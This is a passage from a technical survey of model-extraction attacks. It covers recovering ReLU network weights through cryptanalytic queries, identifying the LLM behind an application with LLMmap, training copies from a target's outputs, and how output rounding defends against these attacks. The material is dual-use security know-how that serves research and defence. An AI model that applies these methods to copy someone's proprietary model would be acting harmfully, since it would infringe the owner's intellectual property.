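If the finished model has *w* = 1, then λ = (1 + 2) / 1 = 3. A model with many weights gives one such equation per weight, and the attacker finds the λ that best fits all the equations. For several kinds of regression, Wang and Gong's estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. Rounding the published weights made the estimates worse, but for one kind of regression the error stayed around one part in 1,000 even when the weights were rounded to one decimal place.

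The method is designed for customers of a training service, who supply the data themselves. Finding a good λ usually requires training the model many times. A customer can have the service do this on a small sample, calculate the λ the service chose, and then train on the full dataset without paying for another search. If the service hides the weights, the customer must extract them before calculating λ, for example with Tramèr and colleagues' equations.

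Wang and Gong's method requires the model's training data, so it is of little use to someone copying another company's model, who rarely has that data. Wang and Gong also leave inferring network architectures to future work.

### Identifying a language model

Many applications are built on a language model that another company developed, and the application's owner may not say which one. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model by asking the application a few carefully chosen questions and analysing the answers. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight interactions. It is designed to work even when the application adds its own hidden instructions, supplies the model with retrieved documents or makes the wording of the answers more random.

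*Invisible Traces* (2025), which uses LLMmap as one of its techniques, sets out two criteria for choosing the questions. The answers should differ between model versions but stay consistent when the same version runs under different settings. Asking for the capital of France would fail the first criterion because nearly every model gives the same answer, and asking for a random number might fail the second.

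If a model's developer has published its weights, an attacker who identifies the model can download them and only needs to copy whatever the application's owner changed. An attacker who learns the name of a proprietary model gets no access to its weights and may learn little about its architecture, although token probabilities can reveal its width, as a later section explains. The name may still help the attacker choose a substitute, because a student can learn more from a teacher that shares its base model.

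## When can the exact weights of a network be recovered?

An attacker who calculates a network's weights instead of training a copy can get a functionally equivalent network, and doesn't need data resembling the target's training set. Tramèr and colleagues did this for logistic regression by solving equations, and related methods work on small neural networks. But the outputs usually have to be extremely precise, and for most of these attacks the attacker must also know the number of layers and the width of each.

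### Bends in the output

Like Milli and colleagues' attack with gradients, these attacks rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, which means that a graph of the output along any line through the input space consists of straight segments joined at bends. At each bend, one neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, and the slope of the output jumps as that neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

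*f*(*x*) = 1.5 · ReLU(2*x* − 3) + 1

The attacker knows the form of this equation but none of its four numbers, and makes four queries:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The slope is 0 between the first two inputs and 3 between the last two. The two straight lines, *y* = 1 and *y* = 3*x* − 3.5, meet at *x* = 1.5. A fifth query at 1.5 returns 1, the value at which the lines meet, so there is a single bend. If there had been several bends, the output would almost certainly have been different, and the attacker would have searched smaller intervals.

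The neuron's sum, *wx* + *b*, is zero at the bend, so *b* = −1.5*w*. The slope changes by 3, so the weight into the neuron times the weight out of it is 3. The attacker can set *w* = 1 and write

copy(*x*) = 3 · ReLU(*x* − 1.5) + 1

This equals the target for every *x*, though three of the four numbers are different. With two inputs, the attacker would measure the change in slope along each. If the changes were 3 and −6, the second weight would be −2 times the first.

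Queries cannot reveal a neuron's true scale, as mentioned at the start. They also cannot reveal the order of the neurons within a layer, because swapping two neurons together with their weights doesn't change any output. "Exact" recovery therefore means recovering the weights except for the neurons' order and scale.

A bend also doesn't show on which side the neuron is on. For every *x*,

3 · ReLU(*x* − 1.5) = 3 · ReLU(1.5 − *x*) + 3*x* − 4.5

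A neuron that switches on to the right is thus equivalent to one that switches on to the left, plus a straight line. Nothing in the example supplies that line, so the zero slope on the left shows that the neuron is off there. In a larger network, other neurons can supply the line, so the slope may not show which side the neuron is active on. Working out this side, known as the neuron's sign, was the main obstacle to copying large networks for several years.

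### Networks with one hidden layer

Jagielski and colleagues used bends to copy networks with one hidden layer and an output layer. They estimated slopes from the service's outputs, so they didn't need gradients from it, but the outputs had to be logits in 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits.

As in Milli and colleagues' attack, the attacker searches for bends along a random line. Each neuron's sum rises or falls steadily along the line, so each neuron switches exactly once, producing one bend, and a long enough line crosses every bend. Intersecting the two straight segments on either side of a bend, as in the example, locates it to more than 20 binary digits with a handful of queries, whereas bisection would take about one query per digit. An attacker could also find the width of such a network by counting the bends.

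At each bend, the attacker measures the change in slope along every input feature and divides it by the change along the first. This gives the relative sizes of the neuron's weights but not whether they are positive or negative. To compare the signs of two weights, the attacker changes both features at once. The changes in slope add up if the weights have the same sign and offset each other if they don't.

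To find which side of its bend each neuron is active on, the attacker calculates an input that makes every hidden neuron's sum zero, then shifts one neuron's sum up and down by 1. Only the shift that activates the neuron affects the output. This step works only if the network has fewer hidden neurons than input features. The attacker then solves linear equations to recover the output layer.

On networks trained to recognise MNIST digits, the attack took about 150,000 queries for a network with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000, or roughly 12 queries per parameter. Fidelity on test images was 100% for the smaller networks and 99.98% for the largest. CIFAR-10 networks of the same size were equally easy to copy, because the attacker calculates the queries and doesn't use natural images.

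About one slope measurement in 10,000 went wrong. A single wrong weight does little damage by itself, but it also makes the neuron's bias wrong, which affects every input. The team repaired such copies by keeping the calculated weights and training only a correction to the biases and a new output layer. In one bad case, this raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%. Copying a network with 400,000 parameters took 4.8 million queries, and the repaired copy reached 99.31% fidelity. Every adversarial example made with the repaired copies also fooled the original networks.

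### Deeper networks, one layer at a time

In a deeper network, the attacker doesn't know which layer a bend comes from and can't directly control the inputs to later layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) solves both problems for small networks. It treats extraction as a form of codebreaking in which the weights are the secret key and the attacker chooses the messages. Unlike ciphers, neural networks aren't designed to withstand this kind of attack.

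The attacker first applies the one-layer method at every bend. If a bend comes from a first-layer neuron, the method recovers that neuron's weights, and it recovers the same weights at the neuron's other bends. Bends from a deeper neuron give inconsistent results, because its inputs pass through the first layer, where different neurons are active for different inputs. The attacker therefore keeps the sets of weights that turn up more than once. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer.

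For the next layer, the attacker can't vary one input at a time, so they move in several random directions and solve equations for the weights. On average, half of the previous layer's neurons are off at any bend, which hides the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore needs several bends from the same neuron to recover all its weights. They combine the partial results, using the weights that appear in more than one to match the scales.

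Small errors grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, enough to make the third unrecoverable. To prevent this, the team used the approximate weights to predict where each neuron should switch, queried the network near those points to find where it actually switched, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

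In the table, 80-40-20-1 means 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error in the copy's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

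The earlier one-layer attack needed only 1.2 million queries for the 784-128-1 network, but the copy's output could differ from the target's by up to 34 on some inputs. A copy can agree with its target on nearly all test images and still be far from functionally equivalent.

The attacker needs the width of each layer to know when they have found all of its neurons, because a missing neuron spoils the recovery of every later layer. They use the number of layers to know when only the final linear layer remains. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov believed future attacks could do without this knowledge. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address that case.

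### Why rounding hides the bends

To measure a slope, the attacker subtracts two outputs and divides by the distance between the inputs. That distance must be tiny in a network with hundreds of neurons, because a longer step may cross another bend. Dividing by a tiny number magnifies any rounding error.

Suppose the attacker of the one-neuron example takes steps of 0.001 and the service rounds to two decimals:

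| Input | Exact output | Rounded output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.000 | 2.500 | 2.50 |
| 2.001 | 2.503 | 2.50 |
| 2.002 | 2.506 | 2.51 |

The true slope is 3, but the rounded outputs give a slope of 0 for the first step and 10 for the second. The attacker would therefore detect false bends and miss real ones. With 64-bit outputs, the same steps give the slope correct to about 12 digits.

Rounding outputs did little harm to copies trained from probabilities or to the earlier attack on logistic regression, which never subtracts nearly equal outputs. It is a much stronger defence against calculating a network's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov acknowledge that adding noise or returning only labels easily breaks their attack.

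### Finding the signs faster

When each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, the attacker can determine the neurons' signs one at a time. Otherwise, the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, and 256 neurons have 2²⁵⁶, far too many for any computer to try.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced this search with a test on each neuron. At a bend, the attacker moves the input slightly in the direction that changes the neuron's sum most, then the same distance in the opposite direction. The output should change more on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron passes the change forward only when it is on. Other neurons also react and can reverse the result, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 bends and takes a majority vote.

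The team tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. The vote gave the wrong sign for 10 of the 2,048 neurons. All ten were among the least certain results, which the method marks for a second analysis. Faster algebraic methods worked for the first two layers and the last. The whole sign search would take about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

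The 30 minutes doesn't include finding the weights, because the experiment recovered only the signs. Foerster and colleagues later ran the complete attack on networks with up to 100 hidden neurons and found that finding the weights took most of the time. Copying the CIFAR-10 network would therefore probably take much longer than 30 minutes.

The same team points out that bends remain visible after softmax, so the attacker can use probabilities instead of logits, as long as the probabilities are just as precise.

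### Working from labels alone

An attacker who receives only labels can't see most bends, since the label usually stays the same across them. The attacker can see only the decision boundary, but this boundary is made of flat pieces and also bends where a neuron switches.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), by Chen, Dong and colleagues, presents the first functionally equivalent extraction of ReLU networks from labels. It covers networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but none that it extracted had more than four hidden neurons. The number of parameters can be misleading because a network with a few neurons that each take thousands of inputs has many weights but only a few unknown signs.

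*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for much larger networks. With three input features, for example, the decision boundary is a surface made of flat pieces, like folded paper, with creases where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker follows one piece to a crease and measures the angles of the pieces on both sides to find the line of the crease. The inputs at which that neuron switches form a plane containing this line, but many planes contain the same line. A second crease from the same neuron, elsewhere on the boundary, determines the plane and so gives the neuron's weights up to scale.

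To find the sign, the attacker measures how far the flat piece on each side of the crease extends. When the neuron is on, it adds to the changes in later layers, so another neuron tends to switch sooner and the piece on that side is usually shorter. Some creases favour the wrong sign, so the attacker needs to measure many of them. If 55% favour the correct sign, the attacker needs about 1,000 creases for 99% confidence.

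The test network had 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Most weights were correct to at least 18 binary digits, and all the signs were correct. Finding the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPUs, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours.

This was a test of the method's parts, not a complete attack. For each layer, the team assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier ones. They left out the weeks it would have taken to work out which creases belong to the same neuron. They also calculated the boundary's angles from the target's weights, whereas a real attacker would have to measure those angles through queries.

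Those measurements would take nearly 200 billion queries, which would cost about $18 million at the $0.0001 per query that Amazon once charged. Measuring the angle of one flat piece takes a separate bisection for each of about 3,071 directions, or about 92,000 queries at 30 per bisection. The total assumes a million creases, roughly the scale the paper describes, with two pieces at each. A better implementation might need far fewer queries, but attackers who train a copy from labels often use fewer than 100,000.

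An attacker who sees only labels must still locate the decision boundary very precisely. This requires the service to accept inputs that differ by tiny amounts and to compute with enough digits to tell them apart.

The paper's title calls the attack polynomial-time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this. If a neuron is on for almost every input, the attacker may never see it switch off, and one such neuron can stop the attack. Ito and colleagues show that finding an input that switches it off can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. It isn't clear how often this matters, because Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on neurons only in untrained networks, though their trained networks did contain neurons that were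 always off.

Several papers from 2026 improve parts of the label-only attack. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* replaces the slow step of matching creases to neurons, which speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude. It also extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. *Normal Alignment* finds signs more reliably in experiments with images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* addresses the complete attack, which the 2024 team left to future work.

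### Networks that resist extraction

No attack can recover every ReLU network efficiently, even from perfect logits. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks of width 3*k* and depth 2 require on the order of *p*ᵏ queries, where *p* is the number of values an input feature can take.

Three ReLU neurons can produce a bump, an output that is positive only when one feature lies in a narrow range:

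ReLU(*x* − *a*) + ReLU(*x* − *b*) − 2 · ReLU(*x* − (*a* + *b*)/2)

This bump is zero below *a*, rises until halfway between *a* and *b*, falls back to zero at *b* and stays there. The network builds one bump for each of *k* features, scaled to a height of 1. A final neuron adds the bumps and subtracts *k* − 1. The result is positive only if all *k* features are within their ranges, and otherwise the network outputs zero.

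If each of the *k* features has *p* possible ranges, there are *p*ᵏ combinations. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the attacker has to try them all. For ordinary pixels, *p* is 256. With *k* = 8, the network needs only 24 neurons in its first layer, but the attacker may need 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, queries. The bends in the first layer don't help the attacker, because the final neuron hides them for nearly all inputs.

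This resembles the decision tree that outputs "yes" for a single number among a thousand. A copy that always outputs zero would be correct on almost every input, so the theorem limits exact recovery but does not rule out useful copies. The practical attacks assume that every neuron has a visible effect somewhere the attacker can find, which excludes such cases.

The attacker must also be able to choose the queries. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-neuron network could have produced a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Their result applies to neurons with an on/off output rather than ReLU.

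### How far the attacks are from deployed models

The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are only about 52% accurate because they are plain fully connected networks, whereas a vision transformer reaches 99.5%. The networks in the experiments have around a million parameters, compared with more than 100 million for VGG-16. Even on networks this small, the researchers tested only parts of the attack.

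Fully connected ReLU networks remain the main target. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes this kind of extraction as a method for reconstructing them. A convolutional network can be written as a fully connected one, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their attack to work on it unchanged, but they didn't test this. Smooth activation functions, which many transformers use, have no bends for these attacks to find. Asselineau and colleagues presented a paper on extracting networks with "non-linear activations" at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026.

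Leaky ReLU is a smaller change from ordinary ReLU. It shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, so a neuron never blocks its inputs completely. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network when it used leaky ReLU, and none when it used ordinary ReLU. Leaky ReLU didn't improve recovery for every architecture and layer, and the attacker in these experiments had access to the target's gradients and parameters.

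The way services handle inputs and outputs also makes exact recovery harder. Ordinary picture files store pixels as whole numbers, so an attacker who can only submit such files can't take steps small enough to find a bend. Providers also often run large models in 16-bit precision, which leaves only about three significant digits. With text, an attacker can't move a small distance from one word towards another, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues list both text inputs and transformers as open problems. Token probabilities can still reveal part of the structure of a language model's last layer, because that layer is linear.

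## How close must the attacker's data be to the training data?

An attacker who calculates a network's weights can start from random inputs. Most attackers instead train a copy on the target's outputs, and the copy is reliable only on inputs similar to those it was trained on.

### Why a copy fails on unfamiliar inputs

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* explains this with a linear classifier. The inputs are points on a plane, and a straight line separates the two classes. The line has two unknowns, its slope and its position, so two well-placed queries are enough to learn it. The copy is then correct across the whole plane, even far from both queries.

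This works only if the boundary is the same line everywhere. Customers' inputs usually fill a small region of the plane, and the training data determined the target's boundary only there. Elsewhere the target still gives an output, but its boundaries may have nothing to do with the task. An attacker who doesn't know where the region is has to learn those boundaries too. In the paper's example, adding unrelated boundaries outside the region raises the number of queries from 2 to 6, and then to at least 10. The extra queries don't make the copy any better on customers' inputs.

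An attacker whose queries all fall outside the region does worse, because the copy's boundary inside the region is then only a guess. Similar data helps partly because it shows the attacker where the region is.

For images, this region is a tiny part of the input space. A 32 × 32 pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all possible combinations look like static. Jagielski and colleagues say this is why matching a target on natural data is much easier than matching it on all possible inputs.

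Real networks are less arbitrary than the example. A network that has learned to detect edges and fur applies the same detectors to any picture. An attacker can therefore learn something about how it handles familiar pictures from its outputs for unfamiliar ones, though only experiments can show how much.

### Which datasets are close enough?

In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues used several sets of images to copy two classifiers. One target recognised the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the other read digits in photographs of house numbers. Each copy learned from the target's probability vectors for at most 50,000 different images. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

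| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 target (95.5% accurate) | House-number target (96.2% accurate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| House numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| House numbers, five of the ten digits only | not tested | 96.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the copy's accuracy falls steadily as the attacker's images become less similar to the training data, and a copy trained on noise does no better than guessing. The attacker lost only two points of accuracy by using CIFAR-100, which has different classes from CIFAR-10 but comes from the same large collection of small photographs. The attacker therefore did not need pictures of the objects the target was trained to recognize.

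The house-number results show that sharing a subject isn't enough either. A copy trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles read house numbers better than one trained on MNIST's digits. MNIST images are grey and slightly smaller than the target's inputs, so the team had to enlarge them and repeat them in all three colour channels. They also lack the colours, lighting and clutter of a street photograph.

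The distance between two datasets can't explain everything either, because swapping their roles changes the result. House numbers gave a poor copy of the CIFAR-10 target (66.6%), while CIFAR-10 images gave an excellent copy of the house-number target (96.0%). Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simple enough task for a copy to learn even from noise. *Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, suggests that the complexity of the images matters instead. In that study, attacks worked better when the attacker's images were more complex than the target's training images, and generally worse when they were simpler. Both explanations fit the table, since the 84.1% from noise supports the first and the poor results from MNIST compared with CIFAR-10 images support the second.

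The copy trained on images of only five of the ten digits still reached 96.1%, probably because the target's probability vectors include probabilities for the other five. House-number photographs also often include parts of neighbouring digits, which may have helped.

To vary similarity more gradually, Truong and colleagues blended each CIFAR-10 image with an unrelated one:

query = (1 − λ) · CIFAR-10 image + λ · unrelated image

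The copy's accuracy fell as λ rose from 0 to 1, whether the unrelated images were house numbers or handwritten digits. But an equal blend of a frog and a house number doesn't look like an image from either dataset, so the test partly measures how well a copy can learn from distorted images.

The variety of the attacker's data matters as well as its similarity to the training data. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* used retina scans to attack its Caltech-256, bird, traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the copies were 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. Copies of the same four classifiers made with ImageNet photographs were 70.9% to 94.8% accurate. Retina scans are real photographs, but they all show much the same thing, so they exercise only a few of the features that a bird or traffic-sign classifier uses.

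An attacker may not notice that the data is unsuitable. Attackers usually check a copy by holding back some of the target's outputs and seeing whether the copy predicts them, but those outputs are for images from the attacker's own collection. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attackers tend to overestimate how well the attack has worked when their data is simpler than the target's, and to underestimate it when their data is more complex. All three of their targets classified CIFAR-10 images, so the pattern may not be general.

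### Using similar data without querying it

An attacker who has many similar images but can make only a few queries can still use all the images through semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a very large image classifier, with 193 million weights, that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The target was 84.2% accurate on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

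Their attacker had ImageNet's photographs but ignored the labels. The attacker queried the target with 10% of the photographs, about 130,000, and used the rest for training that needs no labels. This training rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the copy has to predict the angle. To do that, the copy must learn what things look like upright, and the features it learns also help it classify them.

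The best copy was 64.5% accurate. A model trained with the same rotation task, but on ImageNet's own labels for the same 10%, reached 62.5%, and one trained without the task reached 61.2%. The unlabelled photographs therefore improved accuracy without requiring more queries, though the copy was still almost 20 points less accurate than its target.

The number of queried photographs made a much larger difference. Without the rotation exercise, the larger of two substitutes had a top-5 accuracy of 84.8% after the attacker queried 10% of the photographs, and 94.3% after querying all 1.3 million. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right class is among the model's five most likely. Replacing ImageNet's own labels with the target's outputs raised accuracy by 1.3 points with 10% of the photographs and by 0.6 points with all of them.

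The team measured how many queries unlabelled images can save on two smaller tasks. They used MixMatch, in which the copy predicts labels for the unlabelled images and is trained on those predictions as well as on the target's outputs. The CIFAR-10 target was 95.75% accurate and the house-number target was 97.36% accurate.

| Images used to train the copy | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
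| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |
| House numbers, queried images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| House numbers, all images | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |

On both tasks, 250 queries with MixMatch gave a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. Similar data can therefore reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, here by a factor of more than sixteen. The attacker had the target's own training images without the labels, so these results are a best case for the method.

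### How much similar data is enough?

In the comparison from *Beyond Labeling Oracles* described earlier, the copy's accuracy depended heavily on how much training data the attacker held and little on the kind of label. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set (5,000 images), the copy was 79.21% accurate, compared with 95.54% for the target, a recovery ratio of 0.83.

An attacker in this position can keep querying with unrelated images, but each further batch helps less than the one before. Adding 45,000 images of random noise to the 5,000 real ones raised accuracy only to between 81% and 83%. In the paper's other results, an attacker with 1% of the training data and 49,500 photographs of house numbers reached at most 75.33%, while 10% of the training data alone gave 79.21%. An extra 4,500 training images therefore helped more than the 49,500 photographs of house numbers.

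An attacker with 5,000 images can do better than 79.21%. Jagielski and colleagues' copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 86.51% with 4,000 queries and no unlabelled data, presumably because they trained it differently. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* also finds that easy tasks need little data, which agrees with Truong and colleagues' results on house numbers.

Unrelated queries help because an ordinary network treats strange images somewhat as it treats familiar ones. The paper's test with made-up outputs for unfamiliar inputs, described earlier, shows this and is an experimental version of the linear example. The queries lost most of their value once the outputs had no connection to how the target treats familiar inputs.

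### What does stealing a model save?

Stealing a model saves less than it seems to if the attacker needs similar data anyway. Building a classifier from scratch takes images, labels and computing time. An attacker who already has suitable images and trains a substitute on them saves only the labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* concludes that the target is then mainly a labelling service, and asks whether using it is cheaper than paying people to label the images.

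The paper puts the price of human labels at $2,400. It attributes this price to Google, but the calculation uses Amazon's rate, and Google's would have given $2,000. Dividing the price by the number of queries gives the most an attacker can pay per query before the attack costs more than the labels:

| Queries in the attack | Break-even price at $2,400 | Break-even price at $2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
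| 20 million | $0.00012 | $0.00010 |
| 3,000 | $0.80 | $0.67 |

The mix-up matters little in the second row, but in the first it could determine whether the attack is cheaper than buying labels. At the $0.0001 per query that Amazon once charged for predictions, 20 million queries cost $2,000, which is $400 less than Amazon's labels and the same as Google's. Truong and colleagues also used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier without any real images. The estimate leaves out what such an attacker saves by not collecting images, so it makes attacks of this kind look somewhat less worthwhile than they are.

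An attacker who can manage with 3,000 outputs from the target could probably manage with 3,000 labels from people. The cost of 3,000 queries may therefore be better compared with the price of 3,000 labels than with $2,400 worth of labels, which is clearly more expensive than the attack. If $2,400 pays for labelling all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, one label costs 4.8 cents and 3,000 labels cost $144. The same applies to MixMatch, which was developed for ordinary labelled data. Its 250 queries would replace $12 worth of human labelling. Techniques that make extraction more efficient often make ordinary training more efficient too, which reduces how much an attacker saves by stealing.

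Truong and colleagues also supposed in 2020 that copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with a good set of images might cost nearly as much as training one from scratch. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) says that the cost-effectiveness of extraction is exaggerated and that sophisticated attacks often take more expertise than training a model does.

### Is the target only a labelling service?

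The argument is strongest for tasks like CIFAR-10, where anyone can label an image for a few cents. Medical images need specialists to label them, and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* concedes that extraction may be worthwhile in such cases. Suppose an eye specialist charges $5 to grade a retina scan and a commercial classifier charges 10 cents. Labels for 10,000 scans would cost $50,000 from the specialist and $1,000 from the classifier. The cheaper labels would also be worse. The retina classifier in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* was only 71.1% accurate, so a copy would learn from wrong grades on nearly three scans in ten. The attacker would also still need to find 10,000 scans, which may be harder than finding a specialist.

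For some tasks, human annotators can't label data as well as the target model does. A lender's model, for example, learns from records of who repaid, and an annotator can't tell from a new application whether the applicant will repay. An attacker who has applications but no repayment records can therefore get comparable labels only by querying a lender's model.

A target's outputs can also contain information that is missing from the labels an attacker could otherwise use. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, the target was trained on the same dataset that supplied the true labels, so its outputs could add little to them. Jagielski and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because their target was trained on a billion other pictures. A copy trained on its outputs was two points more accurate than one trained on ImageNet's own labels. But the target was still about 20 points more accurate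 than the copy, so most of what it had learned from the billion pictures did not reach the copy through 130,000 outputs.

The labelling argument also applies only to accuracy, and *Beyond Labeling Oracles* does not cover fidelity. An attacker who wants to study the target's mistakes can't get them from an annotator. On ordinary images, however, two accurate models rarely disagree, so querying the target adds little even to fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the target, and its top-5 fidelity to the target was 95.1%. A copy trained on the target's outputs for the same images reached 96.2%.

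A better test would look at errors alone. Oliynyk and colleagues report joint accuracy, the share of inputs that the target and substitute both classify correctly. Subtracting it from fidelity gives the share on which both make the same mistake. In the five photographs at the start, fidelity and joint accuracy are both 40%, so the copy reproduced none of the target's errors. A copy should be more likely than an independently trained model to repeat the target's peculiar mistakes, so the value of querying ought to be clearest in the mistakes they share.

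### Can attackers get similar data?

Researchers disagree about how close the data must be, and they mostly assert their views rather than test them. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* argues that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled data from the target's domain is realistic, because public datasets, search engines and commercial data vendors can supply such data in any domain. Oliynyk and colleagues agree about images. They consider attacks with images from the target's problem domain potentially the most threatening, yet only 18% of the papers they reviewed had tried them.

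*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) takes the opposite view, that an attacker can rarely find a dataset on the internet that matches the target model's training data in both meaning and statistics. Truong and colleagues add that the most valuable models are often those whose data is hardest to match, because their value comes from that private data.

The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Pictures of birds and household objects are easy to find online, unlike loan applications and hospital scans. The measurements also suggest that an attacker doesn't need to meet the stricter requirement, a match in both meaning and statistics. The attacker lost two points by using CIFAR-100, which had the wrong classes, and ImageNet photographs were good enough for copying a traffic-sign model.

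Some attackers have suitable data because they are in the same business. A rival lender has its own loan applications, and a rival clinic has its own scans. The lender will also eventually learn which borrowers repaid, so it needs someone else's model less than a newcomer would.

An attacker may also obtain similar data after stealing the model. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* points out that once the copy is in service, its users send it the kind of inputs the target was built for. The copy can adapt to these inputs without labels. An attacker who began with no real data can therefore improve a mediocre copy after release, provided it is good enough to attract users.

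## How does an attacker without similar data choose queries?

An attacker can't try every input. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28 × 28 pictures with 256 grey levels per pixel, so an attacker without similar data needs a way to pick useful ones.

Random noise is the simplest choice, but it usually works badly. When Papernot and colleagues queried a digit classifier with random noise, their substitutes did not learn. *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives a likely reason, which is that the attacker gets hardly any examples of some classes. When the researchers sent noise to several image classifiers that returned only labels, the MNIST target labelled a disproportionate share of it "6", and the CIFAR-10 target did the same with "frog". After 100,000 noise queries, the copies had a fidelity of 20.56% on MNIST and 10.62% on CIFAR-10, where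 guessing gives about 10%.

### Altering a few real samples

An attacker with about a hundred suitable examples can make more by altering them. The attack on MetaMind used the pixel-by-pixel steps described at the start, a method called Jacobian-based augmentation. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input. After each round, the attacker retrains the substitute from scratch on the enlarged set.

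Suppose three pixels in a picture have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the substitute's score for the picture's label changes at rates of +0.8, −0.1 and +0.02 as each pixel gets brighter. With a step of 0.1, the pixels in the new picture are 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. The third pixel moves as far as the first because the method uses only the sign of each rate. The attacker calculates the new picture from the substitute's weights, without querying the target model.

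Papernot and colleagues recorded the substitutes' accuracy after each round:

| Round | From 150 MNIST images: queries | Accuracy | From 100 drawn digits: queries | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

With the MNIST images, the last two rounds used 7,200 queries and added less than one point. Altered copies stay fairly close to the originals, so more of them may add little once the attacker has explored the area around each original.

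The attacker can stop the set from doubling every round by switching to altering a fixed number of randomly chosen pictures. If a set of 100 pictures doubles for three rounds and the attacker then adds 400 in each of the next three, the total is 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. Papernot and colleagues found that this did not make the substitute significantly less accurate.

They also got better copies by periodically reversing the direction of the step. They say this helps because after a few rounds many pixels reach the limits of brightness and can't go any further. It may also help because the usual step raises the substitute's score for the picture's current label, which tends to move the picture away from the boundary between classes. A reversed step moves it towards the boundary, where the attacker learns more from a label.

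### Choosing from a large unrelated collection

An attacker with many unrelated pictures but a small query budget has to decide which to send. Active learning uses the substitute to make that choice. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs. The attacker queries a random batch, trains a substitute on the labels, and runs it on the remaining photographs. A selection rule then uses the substitute's predictions to pick the next batch, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

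They compared four rules with random choice:

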